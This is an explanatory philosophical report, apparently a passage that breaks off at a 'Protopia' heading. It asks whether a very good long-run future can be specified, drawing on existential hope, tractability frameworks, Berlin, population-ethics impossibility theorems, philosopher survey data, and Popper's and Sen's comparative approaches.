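# Can the idea of a valuable long-run future be studied, or is it intractable?

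## What the question is and what would make it tractable

Longtermism is the view that improving the future, centuries from now and well beyond, is among the most important things people today can do. Most longtermist work tries to prevent existential catastrophes, such as human extinction, which would destroy much of the future's potential value. A smaller body of writing is about what a very good future would be, and whether anyone can say anything both true and useful about it.

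Vilhelm Skoglund and Beatrice Erkers published *Existential Hope and Existential Risk* in October 2023 on the forum of the effective altruism movement, whose members try to work out how to do the most good with limited resources. They argue that forming a clear idea of very positive futures seems complicated but is worth more effort, because "we haven't tried enough to conclude it is intractable." Whether past attempts support this claim is a separate question from what it means.

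They deliberately leave "very positive futures" undefined and explain only what working on such futures involves, which is trying to identify or bring about something very good for the expected value of the long-term future. The term can therefore cover three older ideas: existential hope (the chance of an enormous change for the better), utopia, and positive trajectory change (a lasting improvement in the path the world follows). Their examples of such work include widening moral concern to non-human sentient beings, creating institutions that better represent future generations, and developing techniques that might give sentient AI systems, if any exist, better lives.

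They argue first that the work would help set priorities. How much to spend on the long run rather than on present needs depends on how good the future might be. So does the choice between preventing extinction and improving the world that survivors would inherit. If survival would by default lead to a mediocre future, some effort should shift to improving it. They also expect the study to reveal interventions that nobody has looked for. Finally, they think attractive accounts of the future, which they find scarce compared with dystopias, could draw people into long-term work, including technologists who dislike talk of risk.

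Skoglund and Erkers declare an interest, since Erkers was running the existential hope programme at the Foresight Institute, a technology non-profit, and Skoglund is her partner. But they ask only for enough resources to get clearer about the question, alongside work on existential risk. They also concede that it is far from obvious how to gain more information about it, which by their own standard counts against tractability.

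### Definitions that leave value open

The account in *Existential Risk and Existential Hope* (Cotton-Barratt and Ord, 2015) depends mainly on the idea of expected value, which is the average value of the possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. The paper uses it to repair an earlier definition by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who had described existential risks as threatening extinction or the permanent and drastic destruction of humanity's potential. If a totalitarian regime took over the world and left only a slight chance of escape, the takeover would seem like an existential catastrophe. But if people did escape, the loss would not have been permanent, so the takeover would not fit Bostrom's definition.

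Cotton-Barratt and Ord avoid the puzzle by treating loss as a matter of degree. They define an existential catastrophe as an event that causes the loss of a large fraction of expected value. Entering the regime is one such event, and later losing the chance of escape would be another. An existential eucatastrophe is an event after which there is much more expected value than before. Tolkien coined the word "eucatastrophe" for the sudden good turn at the end of a fairy tale. Escape from the regime would be a eucatastrophe, and the origin of life probably was one. Existential hope is the chance of a eucatastrophe.

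They use "value" to mean whatever we care about. That definition leaves a lot open, as an invented example shows. An event changes the odds among three futures, and two people, Ana and Ben, agree on all the probabilities.

| Future | Probability before | Probability after | Value for Ana | Value for Ben |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humans live well on Earth | 0.80 | 0.05 | 10 | 10 |
| Digital minds replace humans and settle space | 0.10 | 0.85 | 100 | 0 |
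| Extinction, with no successors | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0 | 0 |

For Ana, expected value rises from 18 to 85.5, so the event is a eucatastrophe. For Ben, it falls from 8 to 0.5, a loss of about 94 per cent, so the same event is an existential catastrophe. Both have applied the definitions correctly. The definitions presuppose a ranking of futures but don't supply one, and they also presuppose a judgement of how much better one future is than another. If Ana valued the digital future at 11 instead of 100, she would still rank it first, but expected value would rise only from 9.1 to 9.85, and the event would not be a eucatastrophe.

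In *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, Greaves (2023) makes the definition more exact but does not close this gap. She compares the loss with the value that immediate, painless extinction would remove, and suggests that a "large fraction" could be 90 per cent, though 50 per cent would also be reasonable. Ben's loss meets either threshold. Greaves adds that even the badness of extinction depends on a theory of value. Early extinction is enormously bad if the goodness of a world is the sum of the welfare of everyone who ever lives in it, but this is much less clear on views that tie goodness to effects on particular people.

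People who work on existential risk therefore rely on a ranking too, but a coarse one will often do. Skoglund and Erkers note that people who disagree about which good things the future should contain can still agree on wanting humanity to survive. Greaves gives a reason not to separate the two kinds of work too sharply. If a development would make the future far better than it would otherwise be, and its probability is now middling, then raising that probability both reduces existential risk and increases existential hope. Reducing risk and increasing hope are distinct when the development is already close to certain or close to ruled out. She leaves open whether there are plausible eucatastrophes that people can effectively promote.

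### Three things "intractable" can mean

Someone who doubts that the missing ranking can be supplied might have any of three complaints. This three-way division is this report's own; Skoglund and Erkers use the word "intractable" without distinguishing different senses of it.

The most radical objection is that the concept of a valuable future doesn't refer to anything definite. The phrase "the largest whole number" is grammatical but refers to nothing, and "a truly valuable future" may be similar, because people judge futures by conflicting standards and no fact settles which standard is right. If so, the question has no answer for research to find.

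A milder objection accepts that the idea is meaningful and that some futures are better than others, but holds that present-day descriptions of the better ones are empty or badly wrong. Someone in the year 1000 might have had much to gain from the modern world and still have been unable to describe it, because they lacked the concepts.

A description of a valuable future might also be accurate but fail to guide action. We may not know which present choices make that future more likely, or the effects of those choices may disappear within a few generations. Skoglund and Erkers list a similar objection to their own proposal. They say that, apart from reducing existential risk, we may be unable to find actions whose effects on the long-term future are large, lasting and contingent (would not have happened anyway).

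These complaints call for different evidence. Arguments about the nature of value bear on whether the concept has content, and attempts to describe a good future bear on whether people can do so. Only knowledge of causes, much of it historical, bears on whether the concept can guide action. Skoglund and Erkers's remark that too little has been tried is about conceptualising good futures, so it mainly answers the complaint about description. More attempts would not help if the concept were empty, and even with a successful description, people might not know what to do. Guidance may also be available without a full description, which is the hope behind viatopia, William MacAskill's term for a halfway stage from which a society has good prospects of reaching one of the best possible futures, even if nobody there knows yet what such a future would be like.

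### Tractability as a quantity

Outside philosophy "intractable" usually just means very hard. People who set priorities among global problems use a more exact notion, which is a matter of degree. According to the EA Forum's *ITN framework* entry, Holden Karnofsky developed the approach around 2013 for the charity evaluator GiveWell, and Owen Cotton-Barratt gave it a quantitative form in late 2014. 80,000 Hours' *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact*, from an organisation that advises people on careers, breaks the good done by an extra dollar (or an extra worker) into three factors:

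- Scale: the good done for each per cent of the problem solved.
- Solvability, or tractability: the per cent of the problem solved for each per cent increase in resources.
- Neglectedness: the per cent increase in resources that one extra dollar represents.

Multiplying a problem's scale, solvability and neglectedness cancels the intermediate units and gives the good done per dollar. To score solvability, 80,000 Hours asks what share of the remaining problem would be solved if direct effort doubled, on a scale from 100 per cent down to 0.01 per cent. A low score does not by itself rule out a problem, because great scale or neglectedness can make up for it.

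In *Introducing Better Futures*, MacAskill (2025) applies the framework to a subject close to Skoglund and Erkers's. He separates Surviving, the avoidance of near-term catastrophes that leave a future of roughly zero value, from Flourishing, the quality of the future if humanity does avoid them. He thinks Flourishing is greater in scale and more neglected, but probably less tractable. His illustration, given in a *Summary of William MacAskill's "Better Futures"*, assumes an 80 per cent chance of survival and a future that, given survival, achieves 10 per cent of the best feasible value. Guaranteeing survival would then add 2 percentage points of that value (20 per cent of 10). Perfecting the future that follows survival would add 72 (80 per cent of 90), which is 36 times as much. Leaving neglectedness aside, work on Flourishing would have to be 36 times less tractable to lose its advantage.

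Kwa (2022) argues in *Most problems fall within a 100x tractability range* that tractability varies less than people assume. His baseline is a problem with a 10 per cent chance of being solved if resources double, and he supposes that each further doubling produces about the same progress. A problem ten times less tractable would then need ten doublings, roughly a thousandfold increase, to reach the same 10 per cent, and he thinks few solvable problems are that hard to make progress on. A gap of 36 fits inside his 100x range, so the illustration does not settle the matter.

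Kwa's exceptions matter more here than his rule. He says a problem can be far less tractable if it has no solution even in theory, or if nobody has a plan of attack, and gives teleportation as an example of both. The study of valuable futures would fall under the first exception if the concept is empty, and under the second if it has content but no one knows how to get better at describing it.

Neglect is ambiguous evidence about whether a problem is tractable. 80,000 Hours argues that a problem nobody has worked on could easily turn out to be more solvable than people think, but a commenter on Kwa's essay says that extreme neglect is often a sign of a hidden barrier.

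In an essay, Cotton-Barratt discusses problems whose difficulty people do not know even to the nearest factor of ten. His opening examples include writing down "a concrete description of our values", building an economical fusion reactor, and settling the Goldbach conjecture. For such problems, he suggests spreading belief about the difficulty evenly over orders of magnitude. If a problem could need anything from x to y units of effort, the chance of solving it within z units is then ln(z/x) / ln(y/x).

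Suppose, for illustration, that a problem will take between 10 and 100,000 researcher-years to solve, with a 25 per cent chance that the total falls in each tenfold band. After 100 years of work without success, the first band is ruled out, and the next doubling of effort has about a 10 per cent chance of succeeding. A single extra researcher-year then has roughly a 1 in 700 chance of success, compared with about 1 in 23,000 after 10,000 unsuccessful years. On this reading of "we haven't tried enough", which is the most favourable one, failure after little effort is weak evidence of hopelessness, and early work is worth much more per year than late work.

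However, the model assumes that the problem has a solution, which someone who thinks the concept is empty would deny. It also assumes that people would recognise a solution if they had one. Finally, it treats the problem as solved all at once, but any understanding we gain of good futures will probably come in pieces.

80,000 Hours also insists on fixing the scope of a problem before scoring it with the framework, and warns that narrow, well-chosen problems tend to look better than broad ones. "Very positive futures" is a deliberately loose term, and nobody can say what solving 10 per cent of it would amount to. A single tractability score for the whole subject would therefore mean little, and it is more sensible to look for signs of progress on narrower questions within it.

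### Signs of a workable programme

Four such marks seem reasonable to ask for: answerable questions, narrowing disagreement, results that could change a decision, and a way to notice errors. Both this list and the sorting of complaints above are proposals of this report, not of the works just discussed.

Some questions about the long-run future are clearly answerable. Skoglund and Erkers point to work by Toby Ord that compares ways of changing the world's trajectory. An advancement brings all progress forward by a fixed amount of time, while an enhancement makes every moment of the future better by a fixed proportion. In a future lasting 10,000 years, a 1 per cent enhancement adds as much value as a hundred average years. A one-year advancement, with the end date unchanged, adds at most about one year at the final level of value. If the advancement also brings extinction a year closer, it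 does harm. We can reach these conclusions without deciding what makes a life or a society good, as long as value at different times can be measured on a common scale.

They could also change a decision, since a funder who had planned to speed up progress in general would have reason to look for lasting improvements instead. A better estimate of how good the future will be by default could do the same. Even an accurate picture of paradise would fail this test if it didn't change any present choice.

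Disagreement is harder to judge, because inquiry can make progress without bringing Ana and Ben to the same numbers. They might discover that they differ only over whether digital minds have experiences, a narrower dispute than the one they began with, or that some policies do well on both their scales. It would count against the field if decades of work added new pictures of the good future but gave nobody a reason to give up an old one. Agreement can also come from fashion, or from sceptics leaving the field, so a narrower disagreement counts as progress only if arguments or evidence brought it about.

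Noticing error is probably the hardest requirement. Nobody now alive will see how the far future turns out, and Skoglund and Erkers list among the objections to their proposal that feedback on such work may be even worse than the already poor feedback on reducing existential risk. Researchers would have to rely on mistakes they can observe now, such as a contradiction among principles that had each looked sound, an institution that fails on a small scale in the way its critics predicted, or a described society that people come to reject once they learn how it treats dissenters. Unless researchers can name findings of this kind that would count against their programme, they can't tell a better conception of the future from a more appealing one.

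## The case that a valuable future cannot be specified

Being careful about error would not help if a truly valuable future were a contradiction in terms, or if nobody alive could recognise one. Four arguments lead towards one or the other conclusion. Most come from other debates, such as those about revolutionary politics or the decision to have a child, so it matters how well each applies to the long-run future.

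### Values that conflict

Isaiah Berlin, the historian of ideas, made the first argument in an address that The New York Review of Books published in March 1988 as "On the Pursuit of the Ideal". He had made much the same case a decade earlier in "The Decline of Utopian Ideas in the West".

Berlin traces the belief in a perfect society to three assumptions, which he finds in Plato, the major Western religions and the Enlightenment. They are that every genuine question has exactly one true answer, that there is a dependable way to find it, and that all the true answers fit together into a single whole. On these assumptions, working out the perfect life is like solving a jigsaw puzzle that has a solution, even if people are too weak or too foolish to finish it.

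Reading Machiavelli made Berlin doubt that all genuine values are compatible. Machiavelli wanted a state like the Roman Republic, which needs proud, forceful citizens who know how to seize power and keep it. Christian morality prizes humility and the acceptance of suffering, and people who live by it cannot sustain such a state. Machiavelli offers no higher standard for choosing between the two moralities. Berlin also took from the eighteenth-century thinkers Vico and Herder the idea that whole cultures pursue different ultimate ends. The Homeric Greeks were cruel to the weak, yet they produced the *Iliad*, which people in a gentler age could not have written. Values also conflict within one society, and even within one person. Complete liberty for the powerful is incompatible with a decent life for the weak, and strict justice with mercy.

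A utopian might blame these conflicts on scarcity or ignorance and expect them to disappear in a better world. Berlin replies that the words for these values would then have changed their meaning. Mercy, for example, involves treating people less harshly than justice would allow. If justice and mercy never diverged, there would be no occasion for what we now call mercy. Berlin therefore regards a society that combines all good things as "conceptually incoherent", not just unattainable.

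Berlin's view differs from relativism, on which values are matters of taste, like a preference for coffee or champagne. He thinks there are many ultimate values but a limited number of them, and that people can understand values they do not share. The best reply to his argument accepts this and adds that some societies can be better than others even if none can be perfect. Suppose we score four societies from 0 to 10 on liberty and equality, and no possible society scores 10 on both. The first scores 8 and 3, the second 3 and 8, the third 6 and 6, and the fourth 5 and 4. Someone who refuses to trade liberty against equality cannot rank the first three, but can still say that the fourth is worse than the third on both counts.

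Berlin accepts that people can balance competing claims in particular situations, says that the first public duty is to avoid extremes of suffering, and notes how few people would now defend slavery. He recommends an uneasy equilibrium among values that constantly needs repair. These views amount to a partial, modest description of a good society.

His argument is a stronger objection to calculating the value of possible societies than to comparing them. If liberty and equality have no common measure, there may be no fact about how far apart the first and third societies are in value, so nobody could calculate the expected value of a policy that might lead to either. He also observes that every solution creates new needs, so children who have what their grandparents longed for face problems their grandparents could not foresee. This counts against any description of a final state, but much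 less against a description of how a society should keep correcting itself. His best-known warning, that people who believe in a final harmony will accept any number of deaths to reach it, is close to Karl Popper's objection to utopian planning. It concerns how people act on an ideal, which can be dangerous even if the ideal is coherent.

### Moral error, past and present

In Thomas More's *Utopia* (1516), slaves do the dirtiest work, and a citizen who twice travels outside his district without permission becomes a slave. The rulers in Plato's *Republic* arrange matings among the guardian class through rigged lotteries and raise the children in common. In H. G. Wells's *A Modern Utopia* (1905), people must meet the state's standards of health and solvency before they may have children. These writers were trying to describe admirable societies, but many readers now find parts of those societies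 abhorrent. If thoughtful people have so often put terrible things into their utopias, ours probably contain some that only our successors will notice.

The philosopher Evan Williams gave two versions of this worry in *The Possibility of an Ongoing Moral Catastrophe* (2015). The inductive version is that most past societies were guilty of serious wrongs they did not recognise, and we have no special reason to think we are an exception. The other is that there are many ways to go wrong. Suppose a description of a good future takes a stand on fifteen independent moral questions, such as the treatment of animals or the punishment of criminals, and has a 95 per cent chance of being right about each. It then has only a 46 per cent chance of being right about all fifteen.

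Martin Böhnert's *Whose future?* (2025) suggests why such errors are hard to see from the inside. He draws on Ludwik Fleck, who argued in the early twentieth century that each community of inquirers has a "thought style", a shared readiness to see certain things as problems and certain answers as obvious. Böhnert applies this to the long-term governance of environmental problems, where experts often write about what "we" know and what "we" may lose. He notes that for many Native Americans, the catastrophe others place in the future has already happened. He also cites criticism that the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change gives too little weight to Indigenous knowledge. If he is right, the people best placed to point out an error may be missing from the discussion, and those present may not notice their absence. His subject is who gets to imagine the future, so he supports the argument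 from moral error only indirectly. He also wants more ways of imagining the future, so he is not arguing that people should stop discussing it.

The best reply is that the argument relies on moral knowledge that it seems to rule out. To count slavery as a mistake in More's *Utopia*, we have to know that a good society would not have slaves, which is part of the specification that More lacked. The old utopias also got some things right. More's citizens work six hours a day and tolerate several religions, and Plato opened the highest offices to women. Some of the errors had critics at the time. Aristotle, Plato's pupil, attacked Plato's plan to hold wives and children in common.

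A weakness of this reply is that every generation judges the past by its own standards, so history would look like moral progress to whoever came last, even if values had merely drifted. Defenders of the reply need evidence that people learned something. There is some in the case of slavery, whose supporters relied on false claims about the natural inferiority of the people they enslaved. Other changes in moral opinion may have no such support.

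Any detailed specification of a valuable future written today probably contains a serious error that its writers can't locate. That is a strong reason to avoid lock-in, in which values or institutions become so entrenched that later people cannot change them. But it does not show that the errors are permanent, or that a description with some errors is worse than none.

### Lives that change the person judging them

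L. A. Paul's *Transformative Experience* (2014) begins with a thought experiment in which you are invited to become a vampire. All your friends have accepted, and they tell you that life as a vampire is wonderful, though a human can't understand what it is like. But they now have a vampire's tastes, which raises the question of whether you should trust them.

Paul, a philosopher, separates two effects an experience can have. It may teach you what something is like, which you could not have learned any other way, and it may change what you care about most. Having a first child often does both. Under the usual theory of rational choice, you should pick the option with the highest expected value. Paul argues that a person considering parenthood can't estimate that value by imagining the outcome, because she doesn't know what it would be like for her. It is also unclear whether she should use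 the preferences she has now or the ones she would have afterwards.

The long-run future could involve much larger changes than parenthood. Suppose that people in some future society share their memories directly and no longer care about privacy. We can't imagine that life well enough to say how good it would be. The people living it might praise it sincerely, but they would be in the position of Paul's vampires. On this argument, even a complete outside description of such a society would leave out something we need to know to judge it.

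The philosopher Richard Pettigrew has developed one answer, which is to treat the value of an unfamiliar life as an unknown quantity and estimate it from evidence. A woman without children can find out how satisfied parents like her are, even if she can't imagine being one. Paul objects that someone who decides this way gives up choosing from her own point of view, but that seems less troubling for public decisions about distant generations, which nobody makes to express themselves. The greater difficulty is that nobody has yet lived in the futures in question, so no one can report how satisfying life in them is.

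A better reply is that much of what makes a life good may not depend on how it feels. In PhilPeople's *Survey Results*, from a 2020 poll of professional philosophers, only 13 per cent favoured the view that well-being consists in experiences such as pleasure, while 53 per cent favoured an "objective list" view, on which certain things (knowledge and friendship are common examples) are good for people whatever they feel or want. If the objective list view is right, we can judge some features of an alien society from outside, such as whether its members are free to leave, whether they know the truth about their situation, and whether anyone lives in agony.

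Gradual change would supply some of the missing evidence, because each generation could report on one small step before the next took another. However, people would report on each step only after it had altered them, and a long series of approved steps could lead to a future that nobody at the start would have accepted. Paul suggests that individuals may choose a transformative experience to discover who they will become. That is harder to recommend to a whole civilisation, because people who didn't want to make that discovery would have to undergo the change too.

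### A theorem about populations

Even if the arguments so far are sound, a wiser or more experienced judge might be able to rank futures correctly. The philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius has proved theorems that apply even to such a judge. They belong to population ethics, which compares outcomes that contain different numbers of people. Ranking long-run futures requires such comparisons, since one future might contain a thousand times as many people as another.

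Much of the field starts from what Derek Parfit called the Repugnant Conclusion. If the value of a population is the sum of its members' welfare, then for any population of very happy people there is a better, vastly larger one whose members have lives barely worth living. Most people find this hard to accept. Arrhenius asked whether any ranking could avoid it without implying something just as bad. One of his simpler theorems uses four conditions.

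- Quality: some population of people with very high welfare is at least as good as any population, however large, of people whose lives are barely worth living.
- Dominance Addition: making everyone in a population better off, while adding other people whose lives are worth living, does not make the population worse.
- Inequality Aversion: take a very happy group and any two lower levels of welfare. If enough other people live at the lowest level, it would be at least as good for everyone, including the happy group, to live at the middle level.
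- Egalitarian Dominance: if two populations are the same size, and everyone in the first is equally well off and better off than anyone in the second, the first is better.

Each condition looks reasonable on its own, but the following populations show why no ranking can satisfy all four. Welfare of 100 is very high, and a life with welfare of 1, 2 or 3 is barely worth living.

| Population | Members | Comparison | Condition |
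|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 million people at 100 | Starting point | |
| B | 1 million at 101 and 99 million at 1 | At least as good as A | Dominance Addition |
| C | 100 million at 2 | At least as good as B | Inequality Aversion |
| D | 100 million at 3 | Better than C | Egalitarian Dominance |

In the table, D is better than C, C is at least as good as B, and B is at least as good as A, so D is better than A. But everyone in D has a life barely worth living, and Quality implies that A is at least as good as D, which is a contradiction. The argument doesn't depend on the exact numbers. Inequality Aversion guarantees only that some number of extra people is large enough, and 99 million is convenient because it gives B and C the same total welfare. If a million people are too few for Quality to apply to A, we can start with more and repeat the steps.

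We have to reject at least one of the proof's assumptions, as Budolfson and Spears (2022) also observe about proofs of this kind in *Does the Repugnant Conclusion Have Important Implications for Axiology*. People who rank populations by total welfare reject Quality, while those who rank them by average welfare keep Quality but reject Dominance Addition, since the average falls from 100 in A to 2 in B. A few philosophers, including Larry Temkin, would question whether "better than" always carries over along a chain of comparisons. That would block the proof, but it would also make it hard to say what a ranking of futures is.

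The most direct reply is to accept the Repugnant Conclusion, or at least to stop disqualifying theories for implying it. In *What Should We Agree on about the Repugnant Conclusion?* (Zuber, Venkatesh and colleagues, 2021), a large group of philosophers and economists take the second position. They do not all accept the conclusion, but they agree that a theory can imply it and still be adequate.

Alternatively, one of the conditions may be less plausible than it looks. The step from B to C takes 99 units of welfare from each of a million people to give one unit to each of 99 million others. Someone could care deeply about equality and still reject that exchange. The philosopher Teruji Thomas has argued along these lines that Inequality Aversion does not properly express egalitarian concerns. Arrhenius has other theorems that avoid this objection by moving between welfare levels in slight steps.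 But they assume that a finite number of slight steps can lead from a wonderful life down to one barely worth living, and Thomas points out that this assumption is also questionable.

In an essay on the state of population ethics, Simon Knutsson doubts that the field has failed to find a satisfactory theory. He thinks philosophers have dismissed some older answers because of debatable judgements. He recommends a work by Christoph Fehige, who argued that creating a satisfied preference is no better than never creating it. On such a view Dominance Addition fails, because extra people with mostly good lives would still have some frustrated preferences. A serious drawback is that the view also makes an empty world at least as good as a flourishing one.

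No future discovery will make the four conditions consistent, which sets Arrhenius's result apart from the arguments about ignorance. But the contradiction arises only when a single ranking has to cover populations of different sizes. If two futures contain the same people and everyone is better off in one of them, the theorem doesn't prevent us from preferring it.

### How far philosophers disagree

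If one of Arrhenius's conditions must be rejected, it would help to know whether experts agree on which one. More broadly, agreement in ethics would be some sign that specialists are getting closer to an account of a good future. The figures below, from the 2020 survey, are the percentages of respondents who accepted or leaned towards each answer, excluding people who skipped the question or did not know the issue well enough.

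| Question | Answers |
|---|---|
| Best general theory of ethics | Virtue ethics 37, deontology 32, consequentialism 31 |
| Political philosophy | Egalitarianism 44, communitarianism 27, libertarianism 13 |
| Would you choose immortality? | Yes 45, no 41 |
| Does a person survive having their brain replaced by a digital emulation? | Survives 27, dies 54 |
| Will some future AI systems be conscious? | Yes 39, no 27 |
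| Is capital punishment permissible? | No 75, yes 18 |
| Is abortion in the first trimester permissible? | Yes 82, no 13 |

The first row shows the most basic disagreement. Consequentialists judge acts by their results, deontologists by duties and rights, and virtue ethicists by the character they express. No theory had a majority. Respondents could endorse more than one theory, and among those who chose only one, the split was again close, with 25 per cent for virtue ethics, 21 for consequentialism and 20 for deontology.

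PhilPeople also recorded wide disagreement about immortality, digital minds and emulated brains, questions that are especially relevant to the far future. If Ana and Ben asked philosophers to settle their disagreement about a future of digital minds, they would find philosophers on both sides. Philosophers agree more about particular present-day practices, such as capital punishment and abortion. People can evidently reach the same verdict from different theories, at least on questions that a society has long argued over.

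These figures are limited evidence. The survey covered 1,785 philosophers, fewer than a quarter of those invited, and outside the main English-speaking countries it included only people who publish in English. Agreement on practical questions could reflect shared politics as well as insight.

One argument that a valuable future cannot be specified starts from moral disagreement. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Disagreement* (2021) cites the ancient sceptic Sextus Empiricus, who observed that people disagree about what is good and bad, and concluded that nothing is good or bad by nature. If he was right, the concept of a valuable future is empty. But disagreement alone does not establish his conclusion, because people also disagree about questions that have answers. *Moral Disagreement and Normative Ethics* surveys the conclusions that philosophers have drawn from moral disagreement.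 Some infer that all moral claims are false or that nobody has moral knowledge, while others look for shared foundations or argue for compromise. *Are We climbing the same mountain?* describes the debate among the main moral theories as largely a war, and asks whether philosophers should build a view that learns from all sides.

### Three views and four futures

Even if the theories never converge, they might still imply the same ranking of many futures. Four invented futures illustrate how this could happen. Garden is a small, free and prosperous civilisation. Expansion is an enormous one in which most people do well but some live badly and without rights. In Guardianship, people live comfortably under a kindly regime that hardly anyone can influence. Ruin is a poor tyranny that follows a global collapse.

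| Future | People (billions) | Average welfare | Share who govern themselves | Welfare of the worst off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Garden | 10 | 9 | 100% | 8 |
| Expansion | 1,000 | 6 | 80% | 2 |
| Guardianship | 10 | 7 | 10% | 6 |
| Ruin | 1 | 1 | 0% | 0 |

Three people judge these futures. The first adds up everyone's welfare, the second looks at the share of people who govern themselves, and the third looks at how the worst-off people live. Their rankings, from best to worst, are:

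- Total welfare: Expansion, Garden, Guardianship, Ruin.
- Self-government: Garden, Expansion, Guardianship, Ruin.
- The worst off: Garden, Guardianship, Expansion, Ruin.

Four futures make six pairs, and the three people agree about four of them.

| Pair | Do all three agree? |
|---|---|
| Garden and Ruin | Yes, Garden is better |
| Expansion and Ruin | Yes, Expansion is better |
| Guardianship and Ruin | Yes, Guardianship is better |
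| Garden and Guardianship | Yes, Garden is better |
| Garden and Expansion | No |
| Expansion and Guardianship | No |

Because they disagree, they cannot say whether Garden or Expansion is the best future. But they all prefer Garden to Guardianship, so they can rule out Guardianship as the best. Their agreement goes beyond a shared wish to avoid disaster. If a government had to choose between a path to Garden and a path to Guardianship, these people could advise it without settling their differences.

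Adding risk makes agreement harder. Suppose one policy gives even odds of Garden or Ruin, and another leads to Guardianship for certain. All three people rank Garden above Guardianship and Guardianship above Ruin. Yet the first person prefers the safe policy, because Guardianship has 70 billion units of welfare and the gamble has an expected total of 45.5 billion. The second prefers the gamble, because the expected share of people who govern themselves is 50 per cent, compared with 10 per cent under Guardianship. The third prefers the safe policy, if an expected score of 4 for the worst off is worse than a certain 6. People can therefore agree on the order of some futures and still disagree about what to do, which matters because nearly all decisions about the long run involve risk.

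The more moral views we take seriously, the fewer pairs everyone will rank the same way. Someone who thinks that only suffering matters would also prefer a world with no people to any of the four, and might not rank Ruin last, since Expansion contains so many more people who live badly.

### Impossible in principle, or only difficult

Berlin argues that no amount of wealth or wisdom could produce a society that fully realises every genuine value, and Arrhenius proves that no ranking of populations can meet all four of his conditions. But Skoglund and Erkers count a future as very positive if it is far better than the one we should expect by default. Such futures need not be perfect, and we can recognise some of them without being able to rank every possible population.

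The arguments from moral error and transformative experience show only that a valuable future is difficult to specify. Both depend on who is judging and when. Later people may correct our mistakes, and people who have lived through a change know something about it that we don't, even if it has also shaped their standards. Disagreement among philosophers also shows only difficulty, because a survey of opinions cannot show that a question has no answer.

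A sceptic could combine these difficulties into an argument that a valuable future cannot be specified. Arrhenius shows that we must give up a plausible condition, philosophers disagree about such choices, and perhaps no fact determines who is right. Most philosophers would resist the last step, which is a claim about the nature of morality. In the 2020 survey, 62 per cent accepted or leaned towards moral realism, the view that there are moral facts independent of what anyone thinks, while 26 per cent rejected it or leaned towards rejecting it. Even if the sceptic is right, only the comparisons that depend on the disputed choice have no answer. "The best possible future" might then refer to nothing definite, but Garden would still be better than Ruin.

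## The case for doing without a picture of the ideal, or leaving it to later

People who agree that Garden is better than Ruin can act on that judgement without knowing what the best possible future would be. Such comparisons may be all anyone needs, because people who can recognise the next improvement might keep improving their society indefinitely without a picture of the ideal. Or humanity might need that picture eventually but do well to leave the work to later generations, who may be safer and wiser. Either way, the difficulty of specifying a valuable future would matter much less today.

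### Popper and reforms that people can correct

The rise of fascism and the Second World War prompted Karl Popper, an Austrian-born philosopher of science, to begin *The Open Society and Its Enemies* and *The Poverty of Historicism*, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper*. He wanted to explain where totalitarianism came from, and he partly blamed an approach to reform he called utopian engineering. A utopian engineer decides what the ideal state is, draws up a blueprint of the whole society, and judges every measure by whether it brings society closer to that blueprint.

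Popper recommended piecemeal engineering instead. Reformers look for the worst evils around them, change particular institutions to reduce them, and compare the results with what they expected. This takes practical knowledge, such as which steps would prevent an economic depression (Popper's example, as given in Bailly's notes, *Karl Popper's The Open Society and its Enemies, Chapters 1-3*). Reformers don't need to agree about the final good. Popper thought people could agree more easily about visible problems such as hunger or unemployment than about an ideal society that nobody has seen.

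Popper's main objection to large plans is that nobody can learn from them. Suppose a government replaces its schools, courts, taxes, pensions and land law in the same year, and five years later more people are poor. Any one of the five reforms, or any combination of them, might be responsible, which gives 31 possible explanations. If the government had changed only pensions, and only in some regions, it could have compared those regions with the rest. Popper concluded that reformers should avoid changes so complex that they cannot disentangle causes from effects, because they would not know which part of the plan to correct.

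Politics makes the problem worse. *The Politics of Democracy* quotes Popper's claim that realising an ideal state from a blueprint "demands a strong centralized rule of a few". Rebuilding a whole society harms many people, so the rulers expect complaints and learn to ignore them, including those that would have revealed a mistake. The work also takes longer than a lifetime, and if the next rulers have a different ideal, the sacrifices already made will have been for nothing.

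Popper counted even constitutional reform as piecemeal, so a piecemeal reform need not be small. The test is whether people can find out that a reform has failed and then undo it. That test is hard to meet for the long-run future. If a reform does its harm two centuries later, its effects will be as hard to trace as those of any blueprint. And if a mistake causes human extinction, nobody will be left to correct it. Piecemeal reformers therefore need some foresight about irreversible harm, though they can have that without a picture of the ideal.

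### Sen's comparisons

The economist and philosopher Amartya Sen gives a more general argument for doing without the ideal. He observes that most modern theories of justice start by asking what a perfectly just society would be. *The Idea of Justice* (Sen 2008), a lecture that preceded his book of the same name, argues that the answer is neither necessary nor sufficient for deciding how to make an actual society more just.

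A picture of the ideal isn't necessary for comparing two things, because the comparison concerns only those two. Knowing that Everest is the world's highest mountain doesn't help us find out whether Kilimanjaro is higher than Mount McKinley. Someone can prefer a Picasso to a Dalí without first describing the perfect painting. In Sen's political example, more than 40 million people in the United States lacked medical insurance. We can judge that insuring them all would make the country more just, even if its other faults left it far from perfect, without knowing what perfection requires.

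A picture of the ideal society isn't sufficient for ranking real ones, because societies can fall short in different ways. Suppose one country has a free press and widespread hunger, while another has censorship and enough food for everyone. A perfectly just society would have neither hunger nor censorship, but we can't work out from that which of the two countries is closer to it. We still have to decide how much each failing matters, and once we have, we can compare the countries directly.

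Sen thinks a partial ranking of societies is often enough, and he does not expect people to be able to rank every pair. The three people who judged Garden and its rivals, for example, could agree on four of the six pairs.

A reviewer in La Vie des idées suggests that the mountain analogy hides the hard part, because everyone knows how to measure height, whereas people who argue about justice are partly arguing about what to measure. That is true, but a standard of measurement is different from a description of the best society. Some of Sen's critics answer that thinking about perfect justice helps us discover the standard. It may, but so does thinking about imperfect societies. Guardianship, whose people are comfortable but powerless, is nobody's ideal, but someone who feels uneasy about it has learned that they value self-government.

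Comparisons have to be fairly precise when the results are uncertain. In *Just and Juster*, Estlund (2016) notes that if a theory let us place the alternatives on a line from less just to more just, we could pursue greater "expected justice" without saying which societies count as just. But such a line would show how far apart the alternatives are as well as their order, and partial rankings often leave out those distances, which mattered in the gamble on Garden.

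### Protopia

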